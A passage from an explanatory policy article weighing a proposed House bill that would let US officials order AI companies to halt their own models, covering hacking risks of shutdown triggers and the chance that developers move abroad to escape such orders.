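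The comparison fits some switches better than others. A secret code that let officials turn off chips remotely would be an obvious target for hackers and foreign governments, and anyone who stole it could disable thousands of businesses at once. The House bill would instead have each company keep the ability to stop its own models. Anthropic and every other company that serves a model over the internet can already do this, so the added risk seems modest as long as the government sends an order and a person at the company carries it out. The risk would grow if later rules required direct government access, or if companies automated the shutdown and an attacker could fake the trigger signal.

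Finally, developers and customers might move abroad. CyberScoop's article warns that the bill would undercut American leadership in AI. The June order cut off foreigners' access to an American model. Orders like that give foreign customers a reason to choose a supplier that Washington can't switch off, and Chinese developers give their models away.

But the United States can sometimes influence companies outside its borders. Lawfare recounts how the Swiss bank MBaer dropped its appeal against losing its licence and went into liquidation when an American measure threatened to cut off its access to dollars, even though the measure never became final. An AI developer that needs American chips, cloud services or investors would be exposed to similar pressure, but one with Chinese hardware and money would not.

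This objection matters more the longer the stop lasts. A company can copy its model weights to another country in an afternoon, but it can't quickly find tens of thousands of advanced chips there or persuade all its staff to follow. Few companies would try to move to avoid a two-week emergency stop. A ban with no end date would give them time and a reason to leave, so it would need either international agreement or tight control over where the chips go.
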